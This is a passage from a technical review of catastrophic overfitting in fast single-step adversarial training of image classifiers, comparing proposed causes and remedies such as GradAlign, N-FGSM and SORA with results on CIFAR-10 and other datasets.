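The name is slightly misleading because, as Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli put it, the network overfits to the weak attack and not to the training set. In ordinary overfitting, a network does well on its training images and worse on new ones. After a catastrophic collapse, it resists FGSM but fails under PGD on training and test images alike. The collapse also differs from robust overfitting, which affects only test images. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) nevertheless proposes a common cause for both kinds of failure, the loss of features that several classes share.

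Catastrophic overfitting is more closely related to the gradient masking of the 2016 ImageNet networks. Both kinds of network have reached the degenerate minimum that Tramèr and colleagues described, and in both the input gradient has grown while becoming a poor guide to the loss near the input. In catastrophic overfitting, the network enters this state suddenly, after having had real but moderate robustness.

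It is less clear that the ImageNet networks underwent catastrophic overfitting in the same way. Kurakin and colleagues published iterative results for only one point late in training, so we can't tell from them whether the network had ever been robust. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, FGSM reached at least 95% of the PGD loss until the collapse. On ImageNet at 16/255, the figure for step-LL was only 19% even before adversarial training, so single-step training may never have made the ImageNet networks robust.

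The FGSM-trained CIFAR-10 networks of Mądry and colleagues are a much better match, because their final accuracies look like those of a run after a collapse. Wong and colleagues suggest that catastrophic overfitting may have caused such earlier failures. If so, these networks may have been fairly robust earlier in training, and a PGD test at that point would have shown it.

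## What causes the sudden loss of robustness

Just before the collapse, a single FGSM step finds perturbations almost as harmful as PGD's, but about an epoch later the perturbations it finds are nearly harmless. Researchers have looked for the cause in the shape of the loss around each image, the training images, and how the weights change during training.

### Gradient alignment

FGSM solves the inner maximisation exactly if the input gradient is the same everywhere within the budget. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured how nearly this holds with a quantity they call gradient alignment,

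E[ cos(∇ₓL(θ, x, y), ∇ₓL(θ, x + η, y)) ],

where η is noise drawn uniformly from the allowed box, cos is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, and the average runs over images and noise. Gradient alignment is 1 if the loss is linear within the budget and close to 0 if the gradients at nearby points are unrelated.

In their CIFAR-10 run at 8/255, alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within an epoch, at the same time as robust accuracy fell. The cosine similarity between the FGSM and PGD perturbations fell in the same way. On ImageNet at 2/255 and 4/255, where robust accuracy did not collapse, alignment declined only slowly.

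This coincidence is unsurprising, because if PGD reaches a much higher loss than FGSM, the loss can't be linear within the budget. Low alignment therefore comes close to restating the failure. The high initial alignment is more informative. The ResNet-18 had an alignment of 0.85 with its initial random weights. For networks with one convolutional layer and very many random filters and image patches, Andriushchenko and Flammarion proved that the initial value is at least 0.5, and close to 1 for small budgets. FGSM training therefore works at first because of how people initialise networks, and something later in training destroys the linearity.

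### A single filter

The small network with four convolutional filters, which collapsed at 10/255, was simple enough to inspect. A convolutional filter is a small grid of weights used to compute a weighted sum for each patch of the image. After the collapse, one filter was a variant of the Laplace filter, an edge detector that strongly amplifies fine noise. It kept its direction until the end of training, but its weights and those attached to its output grew far larger than those of the other filters. When Andriushchenko and Flammarion set this filter to zero, alignment rose from 0.08 back to its pre-collapse value of 0.71.

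The ReLU units after the filter explain how it could do so much damage. A patch contributes to the input gradient only if the filter's output there is positive. If one filter dominates the network and every patch has the same output weight, the alignment for an image is

n_both / √(n_clean · n_noisy),

where n_clean and n_noisy count the active patches without and with noise, and n_both counts those active in both cases. The Laplace filter's output was negative on most patches of a clean image, but a little noise made it positive on nearly half of them. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 patches are active on the clean image and 500 on the noisy one, with 10 in common. The alignment is then 10/√(20 × 500) = 0.1.

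Deleting the filter is an intervention, so it shows that this filter destroyed the local linearity of this network. The test measured the recovery of alignment, though, not of robust accuracy. It also does not explain why FGSM training made such a filter grow. In deep networks, Andriushchenko and Flammarion could not find any particular filters responsible for the collapse.

### The length of the perturbation

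The error of a linear approximation grows roughly with the square of the distance, so a shorter perturbation should make FGSM more reliable. Andriushchenko and Flammarion used this to explain why a random start helps. Take a pixel for which the gradient's sign is positive. It starts at a random value between −ε and +ε and moves up by α, and clipping stops it at +ε. The average square of its final change is

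ε²/3 + α²/2 − α³/(6ε).

With the recommended step of α = 1.25ε, the square root of this is 0.89ε. At a budget of 8/255, that is about 7/255 per pixel, compared with 8/255 for plain FGSM. With α = 2ε it is exactly ε, so the random start no longer shortens the perturbation, and networks trained with that step collapsed.

If the random start helps only by shortening the perturbation, plain FGSM with a step of 7/255 and no noise should work just as well. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained CIFAR-10 networks this way with early stopping and five random seeds. Robust accuracy at 8/255 was 45.35%, compared with 45.60% for the random start and 36.35% for the full FGSM step. The shorter step therefore gave nearly all the benefit of the random start. Networks they trained with smaller steps and no early stopping also kept some robustness at budgets well above the one used in training.

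Perturbation length cannot fully explain the collapse, because some longer perturbations also prevent it. When Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli left out the clipping after the random-start step, robust accuracy at 8/255 rose from 43.57% to 47.56%, and the largest budget without collapse rose from 8/255 to 11/255. An unclipped perturbation is always longer than a clipped one with the same step size, and for step sizes above about 0.82ε it is longer than plain FGSM's. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues raise the same objection using N-FGSM, which avoids the collapse with larger perturbations. Random noise seems to do something besides shortening the perturbation.

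### Training only at the maximum distance

Plain FGSM trains only on points at the full distance ε from the image, not on the points in between. Kim, Lee and Lee argued in 2021 that this distorts the boundary between classes, so that the network classifies the point at the end of the step correctly but misclassifies points closer to the image. According to Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli, Kim, Lee and Lee observed that PGD perturbations became smaller during the collapse while the input gradients grew, and that small perturbations then fooled networks that resisted larger ones.

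Their remedy is to look along the FGSM perturbation δ for the nearest point that the network misclassifies,

k* = min{ k between 0 and 1 : the network misclassifies x + kδ },

and to train on x + k*δ. The search needs extra forward passes for each image. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, lists benchmark results for this method on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. It reached 38.3% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 37.3% for plain FGSM training and 44.3% for PGD training, with the best checkpoint selected in each case. The gain over plain FGSM is small, perhaps because the nearest misclassified point is often a weak training example.

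Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli found the same distortion in their own networks. After the collapse, a new boundary lay along the FGSM direction, and short perturbations did more harm than long ones. But this distortion could be a result of the collapse rather than its cause.

Training on one step of DeepFool also led to a collapse, although that attack stops just beyond the estimated boundary. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli found no new boundary along these perturbations, which had become too short to do any harm. PGD examples pushed to the corners of the allowed box lie at the maximum distance, but training on them did not lead to a collapse. Training at the maximum distance is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a collapse.

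### Features planted in the data

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues tried to cause the collapse where it would not normally happen. They added a faint pattern to every image, with a different pattern for each class y:

x̃ = x + βv(y).

Each v(y) is a coarse pattern of light (+1) and dark (−1) areas, and β sets its strength. The modified CIFAR-10 images were then used for FGSM training.

FGSM training on the original images did not collapse at budgets (ε) of 4/255 and 6/255. On the modified images, the result depended on the strength of the added pattern, β. When β was much smaller than ε, the network did not use the pattern and was about as robust as one trained on the original images. When β was much larger than ε, the pattern alone was enough to classify the images robustly. When β was close to ε, robust accuracy fell to zero.

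If a pattern of 8/255 is added to a photograph and the attack budget is 6/255, an attacker can erase three-quarters of the pattern. The photograph's own contribution to the same coarse pattern can mask the remaining two grey levels. The pattern is therefore enough to classify clean images but not attacked ones, so a robust network also has to use the photograph.

To find out which information the networks used, Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues tested them on the original, unmarked images and on images with another class's pattern. With ordinary training, the network learned only the patterns. It was nearly perfect on correctly marked images, no better than chance on the originals and almost always wrong on images with another class's pattern. With PGD training, the network used both the pattern and the photograph. With FGSM training, it also used both until about epoch 8, when its robustness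 collapsed and it went back to using only the patterns.

They also tracked the curvature of the loss, measured as the largest eigenvalue of its matrix of second derivatives with respect to the input. The curvature rose steeply under both FGSM and PGD training before epoch 8. It then levelled off under PGD training, but ended about 100 times higher under FGSM training. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues suggest that combining the pattern with the photograph requires a more non-linear function. PGD finds the harmful points that too much curvature creates, so training on them limits the curvature. FGSM misses them because it uses only the slope at one point. Once the curvature makes FGSM ineffective, learning the harder features no longer lowers the training loss.

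A control experiment supports this. Before adding the patterns, they removed everything in each photograph that overlapped with the patterns, so the network did not need to combine the two. None of the settings they had tried earlier led to a collapse after this change, and the curvature stayed low. They also induced the collapse on CIFAR-100, SVHN and two subsets of ImageNet, and in a wider network.

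These experiments show that features in the data can cause the collapse, but not that they do so in ordinary photographs. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues therefore also removed the fine detail from CIFAR-10 images without adding any features.

| Budget | Images | FGSM training: clean | FGSM training: robust | PGD training: clean | PGD training: robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | Original | 85.6% | 0.0% | 80.9% | 50.6% |
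| 8/255 | Fine detail removed | 81.1% | 47.0% | 80.3% | 49.7% |
| 16/255 | Original | 76.3% | 0.0% | 68.0% | 29.2% |
| 16/255 | Fine detail removed | 78.6% | 0.0% | 66.9% | 28.4% |

At 8/255, removing fine detail prevented the collapse and brought FGSM training within three percentage points of PGD training. This fits the single-filter result, since a Laplace filter responds to fine detail. At 16/255, removing fine detail made no difference. The planted patterns were coarse, so fine detail can't be the only kind of feature involved. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues consider features the most likely cause in general. This is plausible, but the results at 16/255 don't support such a general claim.

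Other researchers also blame shortcuts but explain them differently. *Rethinking Adversarial Training with Neural Tangent Kernel* (2023) assumes that the single-step attack itself creates shortcut features, which do not carry over to test images. This is hard to reconcile with the jump in FGSM accuracy on test images. Lin (2024), in *Layer-Aware Analysis of Catastrophic Overfitting*, attributes the collapse to "pseudo-robust shortcuts" and tries to prevent them by perturbing some layers' weights more than others during training.

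### The comparison with backdoor triggers

In a backdoor attack, someone adds a small pattern, the trigger, to some training images and labels them with a class of their choice. The trained network behaves normally except on images that contain the trigger. A related technique adds such patterns to every image in a dataset but keeps the correct labels. A network trained on these "unlearnable" images learns the patterns and does badly on clean images. Zhao and colleagues argue in a preprint that has not been peer-reviewed that catastrophic overfitting is a weak form of this related technique, with FGSM supplying the patterns.

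Zhao and colleagues propose that a collapsed network has two pathways, one for the content of the image and one for the perturbation. To test this, they compared the signs of the input gradients for different CIFAR-10 classes at 16/255. The sign patterns differed between classes at epoch 5, before the collapse, but their distributions overlapped completely at epoch 20, after it. They infer that the gradient now came mainly through the perturbation pathway. But a trigger has to indicate the class, and sign patterns that hardly differ between classes carry little information about it.

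Their answer is that the patterns still contain a small component specific to each class. They tested this by adding a penalty to the training loss,

−α‖s − m_y‖₂,

where s is the sign pattern for an image and m_y is a running average of the patterns for its class. Minimising this term pushes s away from the class average. With the penalty, random-start training at 16/255 ended with 14.8% accuracy under AutoAttack instead of zero, and clean accuracy fell from 80.8% to 73.3%.

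Zhao and colleagues take this as confirmation that the triggers exist, but other explanations are possible. The sign function has a derivative of zero almost everywhere, so the penalty can change the weights only if the code replaces the sign with something smoother. A penalty on the input gradients may also make the loss less curved, and that alone could prevent the collapse. The trigger account also fits poorly with their finding that, within a class, FGSM perturbations resembled one another less than PGD perturbations did.

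Their second remedy acts on the weights. In collapsed networks, some convolutional weights were far larger than the layer's average absolute weight w̄. The penalty multiplies each weight's distance from w̄ by

exp(|w − w̄|/w̄ − 10),

leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The factor is below 1% for distances of up to five times w̄, reaches 1 at ten times w̄ and then grows very quickly, so the penalty mostly affects extreme weights. All three random-start runs at 16/255 stayed stable with it and ended at 15.7% under AutoAttack. Ordinary L2 weight decay did not prevent the collapse, and clipping the large weights only partly did.

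The best evidence for a link with triggers is that the weight penalty also works on unlearnable images. After ordinary training on CIFAR-10 images with class patterns of 6/255, a ResNet-18 had 10.1% accuracy on clean images. The penalty raised this to 86.5%, close to the 86.9% from adversarial training. But with patterns of 8/255, the penalty raised accuracy only to 46.6%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a network can learn strong patterns without extreme weights.

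### Whether label leaking and the collapse share a cause

The trigger account is close to label leaking, in which the network predicts the true label from the perturbation. He and colleagues' experiment with random labels showed that collapsed networks can do this, though far less reliably at 8/255 than at 16/255. At 8/255, the content of most images affected the prediction more than the label encoded in the perturbation did. A collapsed network does not need to use that label to resist FGSM at 8/255, because it can still recognise the photograph if the perturbation is harmless.

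Higher accuracy on FGSM images than on clean ones is weak evidence of leaking in a collapsed network. After the collapse at 16/255, a random-start ResNet-18 trained by Zhao and colleagues on CIFAR-100 correctly classified 39.4% of clean test images, 47.4% of FGSM images, and 52.4% of images with only random noise added. Random noise contains no information about the label, so the network had apparently become better at classifying perturbed images than clean ones. On CIFAR-10, the collapsed network was less accurate on FGSM images (76.6%) than on clean ones (80.8%).

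Leaking can also occur without a collapse, as in the MNIST network of 2014, which leaked a few labels but kept most of its accuracy under FGSM. The two failures seem to share a condition more than a cause, since both need a loss curved enough for a full gradient step to end at a harmless point. When the true label determines the direction of the step, the network can lower its training loss further by learning that direction, especially at large budgets. Training with steps towards a randomly chosen class would test whether leaking causes the collapse, because the perturbation then contains no information about the true label beyond what the clean image contains. If such training collapses at the same budgets, leaking is not the cause.

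### Small gradients and changes of sign

FGSM moves a pixel by the full budget even if its gradient entry is almost zero. A slight change in the weights can then flip the sign of that entry and change the pixel's perturbation from +ε to −ε. Golgooni, Saberi and colleagues (2021) argued in *ZeroGrad* that such flips cause the collapse. Adversarially trained networks tend to develop sparser input gradients, with many entries near zero, which would explain why the collapse comes late in training.

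Their mathematical argument includes a term for how the attack changes with the weights. The derivative of the sign function is infinite at zero, so they conclude that a network close to a minimum may undergo a huge weight update. In practice, FGSM training omits this term and treats the attacked image as fixed, so the argument does not apply directly. A looser version still makes sense, because if many signs flip at once, the next attack differs greatly from the one the network has just learned to resist.

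Golgooni and colleagues found that, in the epoch of the collapse, the weights they tracked changed most and the perturbations for a fixed batch of images also changed sharply. Both changes could be results of the collapse rather than its cause. Their remedies are a better test of the cause. ZeroGrad sets the smallest entries of each input gradient to zero before the step. MultiGrad computes gradients from three random starts and changes only the pixels where all three gradients have the same sign. The table gives accuracy at 8/255 under 50-step PGD, averaged over two runs.

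| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Random start, step 1.25ε | 45.10% | 0.00% |
| Random start, step ε | not reported | 23.78% |
| ZeroGrad | 47.55% | 25.08% |
| MultiGrad | 47.85% | 25.31% |
| PGD-10 | 50.04% | 26.79% |

With a step of 2ε, training collapsed with a random start alone but not with ZeroGrad, so removing the small gradient entries made a difference. But removing them also shortens the perturbation, because a pixel with a zeroed entry stays at its random starting value. On CIFAR-10, ZeroGrad removes 35% of the entries, which gives a typical change of √(0.65 + 0.35/3) ε, or about 7.0/255 per pixel, compared with 7.1/255 for a random start with a step of 1.25ε. On CIFAR-100, it removes 45%, and the typical change is 6.7/255, close to the 6.5/255 of a random start with a step of ε, which did not collapse either. The shorter perturbation might therefore prevent the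 collapse by itself. Removing the same share of entries at random would show whether it matters that ZeroGrad removes the small ones.

*Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* attributes the loss of robustness to images with large gradients. This is compatible with the explanation based on near-zero gradient entries, because a few large entries can make a gradient long even when many others are close to zero.

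*A Training-Dynamics View of Catastrophic Overfitting* (ICML 2026) attributes the collapse to rapid growth of the mixed Hessian, the matrix M of second derivatives of the loss taken once with respect to the input and once with respect to the weights. A small weight update Δθ changes the input gradient by about MΔθ. A pixel's gradient entry flips sign if the change to it has the opposite sign and a larger magnitude. Signs can flip because the gradient entries are small, which Golgooni and colleagues emphasise, or because M is large, which the ICML paper emphasises. M also appears in the derivation by Golgooni and colleagues.

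The ICML paper's remedy is a penalty based on KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. With it, single-step training reportedly matches or exceeds the robustness of multi-step training. The penalty also makes multi-step training more robust, and the paper presents this as a sign that controlling the mixed Hessian is useful in general. But if the penalty does more than prevent the collapse, its success does not by itself prove what causes the collapse.

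If changes of sign in the gradient cause the collapse, it should be less common when the attack follows the gradient itself, as attacks do when the budget limits Euclidean length, because small gradient entries then move their pixels very little. Mehouachi and Jabari, in *Adaptive Norm Selection Prevents Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, observe that with small perturbations the collapse occurs mostly under the max norm. However, Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues induced it under the Euclidean norm with planted patterns, so the sign function may make a collapse more likely but is not necessary for one.

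### Drift in the weights

In a 2026 preprint, also not peer-reviewed, Pan describes the collapse as a slow drift of the weights that the training loss does not counteract. Pan trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM at 8/255 and, every 100 batches, saved both the current weights and their exponential moving average, which gives recent weights more influence. Over the 100 batches of the collapse, the current network's accuracy under PGD-10 fell from 44% to 11%, while its clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The network with averaged weights kept 44–46% accuracy under PGD-10 throughout.

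Pan then moved the weights in a straight line from their average to their current values and recomputed the FGSM attack at each point. The training loss changed by at most 7.5%. After the collapse, accuracy under PGD-10 fell by 69–77% of its value along the same path. Pan concludes that the loss barely changes in this direction, so noise in the updates can move the weights out of the robust region without training correcting the drift.

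The path may be less flat than it appears from the 7.5% change in loss. Pan's training uses label smoothing of 0.4, which targets roughly 60% confidence in the correct class. With ten classes, this keeps the loss above about 1.4 even for a perfect network, while guessing gives 2.3. If the measured loss includes the smoothing, a 7.5% change is a noticeable part of the range between those two values.

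The measurements also show that the collapse is more gradual than it looks from one epoch to the next. The cosine between the FGSM and PGD directions fell from 0.79 to 0.32 over 200 to 300 batches before robust accuracy dropped. Images lost robustness at different times, starting with those classified by the smallest margin, and the order was similar in a second training run. Three-step PGD did not detect the collapse, as accuracy under it rose to 86% while PGD-10 defeated the network.

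Pan's remedy replaces the current weights with the averaged ones whenever validation accuracy under PGD-10 falls more than eight percentage points below its best value. Pan applied it to a single-step method that penalises differences between the network's outputs on clean and attacked images. Two of four CIFAR-10 runs without resets collapsed and ended below 8% accuracy under AutoAttack, while all four runs with resets available averaged 50.45%.

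The comparison overstates the effect of the resets. Only one of the four runs used any, so one of the two collapses disappeared without a reset. A controlled test on a single run is more convincing. With a threshold of eight points, the reset came in time and the network reached 50.61%. Training was identical up to that point with a threshold of ten points, but the reset came an epoch later and the network ended at 7.94%.

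Resets did not rescue plain FGSM training, which reached only 38.34%. Pan explains that its weights drift with a persistent bias, which eventually shifts the average too. This drift, which Pan measured in plain FGSM training, exposes a serious gap in the theory. A persistent bias means that something pushes the weights in that direction, so random noise can't be the full explanation.

### Competing causes and levels of description

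Most of these accounts could describe the same event. Features in the data may make the loss more curved, which appears as poorly aligned input gradients and, in the weights, as a large filter, extreme values or a growing mixed Hessian. FGSM then misses the harmful perturbations. The planted-pattern experiments connected the data features to FGSM's failure, but it is still unclear which change in the weights comes first.

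The accounts disagree about why the network leaves the robust solution. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues think that easily learned features pull it away, whereas Pan thinks that it drifts away because nothing keeps it there. The bias in plain FGSM training supports the first view. The accounts also disagree about where the damage lies. Deleting one filter restored alignment in a tiny network, and Zhao and colleagues blame a few extreme weights. But in Pan's ResNet-18, restoring the 20% of weight tensors that had changed most raised robust accuracy only from 4.3% to 13.3%, compared with 40.9% before the collapse, so the damage in large networks may be widespread.

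A remedy's success is only moderate evidence for the cause it targets, because many different remedies work and most of them also smooth the loss or weaken the attack. The most specific remedy is GradAlign, a penalty that directly raises gradient alignment. It prevented the collapse in Andriushchenko and Flammarion's tests, but all three GradAlign runs that Zhao and colleagues report at a perturbation size of 16/255 collapsed.

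Experiments that produce and prevent the collapse are stronger evidence, and they point to two causes. With the data unchanged, lengthening the gradient step causes the collapse and shortening the step prevents it. With the attack unchanged, planting patterns in the data causes the collapse at perturbation budgets that are otherwise safe, and removing the overlap between the patterns and the photographs prevents it. Neither cause predicts when a particular run will collapse. Pan found that adding measurements during training, which alters the sequence of random numbers, changed which runs collapsed.

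## Repaired single-step methods compared with multi-step training

Single-step training collapses when the loss curves so much that one long step misses the harmful points. Researchers have tried to prevent this by penalising the curvature, adding more noise, changing the step or correcting the training examples. These repairs are all meant to match the robustness of PGD training in less time. Plain FGSM training runs two forward and backward passes per image and PGD-10 training runs eleven, so a repaired method saves time over PGD-10 only if it takes less than about 5.5 times as long as plain FGSM.

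### Penalising curvature

GradAlign, proposed by Andriushchenko and Flammarion, adds one minus the gradient alignment to the FGSM training loss:

L(θ, x + δ, y) + λ[1 − cos(∇ₓL(θ, x, y), ∇ₓL(θ, x + η, y))].

Here δ is the FGSM perturbation, η is random noise from the allowed box, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

GradAlign's cosine ignores the length of the gradients, which seems to matter at large budgets. Andriushchenko and Flammarion also combined FGSM training with two older penalties. One penalizes the squared length of the input gradient. The other, CURE, penalizes the squared length of the difference between the gradients at the clean image and the FGSM image. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, all three penalties prevented the collapse, and robust accuracy under 50-step PGD was between 46.7% and 47.6%. At 16/255, robust accuracy was 28.9% with GradAlign and 25.4% with CURE. With the penalty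 on gradient length, it averaged only 13.6% with a standard deviation of 11 points, so that penalty probably failed to prevent the collapse in some runs.

GradAlign added little robustness when the network was trained on clean images instead of FGSM examples. The penalty keeps the single step accurate, and the network becomes robust by training on the examples that this step finds.

The GradAlign penalty is slow to compute because it contains input gradients, which training has to differentiate again to update the weights (double backpropagation). Training with it took about three times as long as plain FGSM training. PGD-2 training needs only three passes per image, about 1.5 times as many as FGSM training, and on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 it reached 48.4% robust accuracy, compared with 47.6% for GradAlign. GradAlign is more useful at 16/255, where PGD-2 training often collapses. Adding the penalty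 to PGD-2 there raised average robust accuracy from 9.9% to 29.8%.

The right value of λ depends on the budget and the dataset. On CIFAR-10, Andriushchenko and Flammarion used 0.2 at 8/255 and 2 at 16/255. On SVHN, they used 2.5 at 8/255. They chose these values on the test sets, which favours the method slightly. At 16/255 on CIFAR-10, any λ from 0.25 to 4 gave at least 26% robust accuracy, but training collapsed with smaller values, so the 0.2 used at 8/255 is too small at 16/255. If Zhao and colleagues used a weak penalty, this could explain why GradAlign failed in their tests at 16/255.

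ELLE, a 2024 method by Rocamora and colleagues, avoids double backpropagation by comparing losses instead of gradients. It picks two random points a and b within the budget and a third point between them, c = (1 − t)a + tb. If the loss is linear, its value at c is the corresponding average of its values at a and b, so ELLE penalises the squared difference

[L(c) − (1 − t)L(a) − tL(b)]².

Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) report in *SORA* that ELLE takes three forward and two backward passes and uses about three times as much memory as plain FGSM. Rocamora and colleagues recommend multiplying the penalty by 4,000 to 20,000, but *SORA* reports that on wide networks the result often became too large for the computer to represent, which ruined the training run.

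### Stronger noise without clipping

N-FGSM takes the opposite approach to shortening the perturbation. de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues (2022), in *Make Some Noise*, first add noise η to the image and then take a full gradient step from the noisy image:

x_aug = x + η,

x′ = x_aug + α sign(∇ₓL(θ, x_aug, y)).

N-FGSM draws each entry of η uniformly between −k and +k, with defaults k = 2ε and α = ε. Unlike the random-start method of Wong and colleagues, it does not clip the result back to the budget.

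With a budget of 8/255, a pixel value can therefore change by up to 24 grey levels during training. If the noise is unrelated to the sign of the gradient, the typical change is √(k²/3 + α²), or about 12.2 grey levels, well above the change from the random start or plain FGSM. De Jorge and colleagues justify the larger change by treating the noise as data augmentation, like the usual random cropping and flipping of training images. On this view, the attack starts from the augmented image and stays within ε of it.

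Clipping would undo much of the gradient step. Suppose that ε is 8 grey levels and the noise raises a pixel by 14. A gradient step of +8 would bring the total change to 22, which clipping would reduce to 8, and a step of −8 would bring it to 6. The two results would then differ by only 2 grey levels, instead of 16 without clipping. In the experiments, clipping lowered robust accuracy at 8/255, and the drop was larger with stronger noise.

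Longer perturbations alone do not explain the success of N-FGSM. When de Jorge and colleagues lengthened the gradient step without adding noise, robust accuracy was zero. With noise of strength ε, a step of 1.25ε gave 49.7% robust accuracy at 8/255, but a step of 1.5ε led to a collapse, so longer steps evidently need stronger noise. They also trained the random-start method with a larger budget of 12/255, and its robust accuracy at 8/255 fell from 46.1% to zero.

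The N-FGSM paper suggests that strong noise smooths the loss. In its plots, the loss surface around an image at the end of training looked as regular with N-FGSM as with GradAlign, but distorted with plain FGSM. Strong noise also varies the starting point of the attack, as input dropout did in Tramèr and colleagues' MNIST experiments.

On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, N-FGSM avoided the collapse at every budget in the main comparison. It roughly matched or exceeded GradAlign's robustness and trained three times as fast. At a budget of 10/255 on CIFAR-10, where the random-start method had no robustness left, N-FGSM reached 41.6% robust accuracy. Repairs can also be combined: adding GAT's penalty on differences between the network's outputs for clean and attacked images raised this to 45.0%.

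### Changing the shape or length of the step

Mehouachi and Jabari (2025) limit how far pixels with tiny gradients move by choosing the norm of the training attack according to how concentrated the gradient is. For a budget on the p-norm, the best single step on a linear loss is

δᵢ = ε sign(gᵢ)|gᵢ|^(q−1) / ‖g‖_q^(q−1), with 1/p + 1/q = 1,

where g is the input gradient. As p goes to infinity, q goes to 1 and the formula becomes FGSM. With p = 2, the step follows the gradient itself. If one pixel's gradient is 100 times as large as another's, FGSM moves both equally far, the p = 2 step moves the first pixel 100 times as far, and a step with p = 3 moves it 10 times as far.

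One measure of gradient concentration is the participation ratio, PR = (‖g‖₁/‖g‖₂)². It equals n when all n gradient entries have the same size and 1 when only one entry is non-zero. The cosine between the gradient and the FGSM step is √(PR/n), so the two directions differ more as the gradient becomes more concentrated. Mehouachi and Jabari's method counters this by moving away from the max norm, without noise or an extra penalty. The resulting attack is weaker under the max norm because it no longer changes pixels with small gradients by the full budget.

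Teymourian and colleagues change the length of the step instead. After a network trained at 8/255 had collapsed, they tested it with FGSM steps of many lengths, along and against the gradient signs. Accuracy fell sharply at some lengths, such as 2/255 along the signs and 6/255 against them, but stayed high at others, such as 6/255 along and 2/255 against. They call this epsilon overfitting, because the network has adapted to particular step lengths rather than to the whole allowed region.

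Their remedy, SORA, estimates where the loss peaks along the FGSM direction p = sign(g). The slope in this direction is ‖g‖₁ at the start of the step and p·g′ at the end, where g′ is the gradient at the attacked image. If the slope changes at a constant rate over a step of length α, the loss peaks at

α* = α / (1 − p·g′/‖g‖₁).

With a step of 8/255, the estimated peak is at 16/255 if the final slope is half the initial slope. If the final slope is as steep as the initial slope but negative, the step has overshot the peak, which is estimated to be at 4/255. SORA replaces the α in the numerator with a constant, 0.02 on a pixel scale of 0 to 1, and limits the result to 2ε.

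The estimate takes almost no extra time, because the weight update already runs a backward pass at the attacked image, and extending that pass by one layer produces g′. But g′ is computed too late to change the current attack. SORA therefore keeps a running average of p·g′/‖g‖₁ and uses it for the next batch, so it adapts to the network's typical curvature rather than to the curvature at each image. It starts from a random point within the budget and draws each pixel's step uniformly between 0 and α*. Like N-FGSM, it doesn't clip the total change to the budget.

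On CIFAR-10, α* stayed at its upper limit after a few early batches, so the adaptive rule had little effect. SORA's robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 43.8%, compared with 44.0% for N-FGSM. The rule mattered far more on PathMNIST, a set of medical images on which single-step training collapses easily. Removing the rule lowered accuracy under PGD-10 from 45.6% to 17.2%, while removing the random draw of each pixel's step lowered it only to 45.4%. These results suggest that the adaptive choice of length matters more than the variety in the perturbations, which Teymourian and colleagues stress.

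The same two gradients provide an early warning. In one FGSM run, the cosine between g and g′ began to fall around batch 3,775, about 50 batches before accuracy under FGSM and PGD visibly diverged. Gradient alignment fell at the same time, but measuring it takes extra computation.

### Correcting or reusing training examples

AAER, a 2023 method by Lin, Yu and Liu, targets abnormal adversarial examples, whose loss is lower after the attack than before. These become more common when training collapses, and AAER adds a penalty to counteract them. The penalty has no effect when there are no abnormal examples. In Teymourian and colleagues' tests on TissueMNIST, another medical dataset, AAER and N-FGSM had exactly the same accuracy, 48.15% with a standard deviation of 0.07 points. AAER builds on N-FGSM examples, so the penalty probably never had any effect there. On PathMNIST, where the penalty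 was needed, both methods collapsed to 1.9% accuracy.

Other methods reuse perturbations from earlier in training. FGSM-PGI (Jia et al., 2022) starts each new attack from them. FGSM-PCO (Wang et al., 2024) combines earlier adversarial examples with current ones, so that training does not depend entirely on an attack that may have stopped working. Storing this history takes memory. On Tiny ImageNet, FGSM-PGI used 18.6 GB and FGSM-PCO 13.8 GB, compared with 4.6 GB for plain FGSM.

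Pan, Tang and colleagues published label information elimination (LIET) in 2025. It tries to prevent the collapse by removing label information during training, which directly tests the link between the collapse and label leaking. LIET was among the most robust single-step methods in a later comparison, but FGSM-PGI did almost as well without removing label information, so the result does not establish that leaking causes the collapse.

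### The FastAT Benchmark

Published accuracies are hard to compare because papers use different networks, training schedules and rules for choosing the final weights. *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) therefore reimplements more than twenty methods and trains each in three runs of 100 epochs, with the same optimiser and learning-rate schedule and no additional images. It uses a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and a closely related network for Tiny ImageNet.

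All methods also used label smoothing, and all but one used weight averaging. After training, Pan and Yao kept the network with the highest PGD-10 accuracy on a small set of images held out from the training set and tested it with AutoAttack. They do not state the perturbation budget, but the accuracies are typical of 8/255.

| Method | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | CIFAR-10, training time | CIFAR-100, AutoAttack | Tiny ImageNet, AutoAttack |
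|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain FGSM | 69.2% | 37.3% | 33 min | 16.6% | 14.9% |
| Random start | 77.7% | 43.1% | 32 min | 21.4% | 16.3% |
| GradAlign | 79.4% | 48.0% | 94 min | 25.4% | 17.9% |
| ELLE | 77.8% | 32.5% | 49 min | 21.2% | 18.8% |
| N-FGSM | 78.6% | 47.8% | 32 min | 24.9% | 18.8% |
| AAER with N-FGSM | 77.7% | 47.4% | 31 min | 22.7% | not reported |
| FGSM-PCO | 84.7% | 48.5% | 50 min | 20.0% | 11.2% |
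| FGSM-PGI | 79.7% | 49.9% | 44 min | 26.3% | 19.6% |
| LIET | 80.7% | 50.0% | 43 min | 26.6% | 19.9% |
| PGD without weight averaging | 85.4% | 44.3% | 116 min | 21.4% | 17.0% |
| PGD with weight averaging | 82.4% | 50.5% | 117 min | 26.9% | 19.8% |

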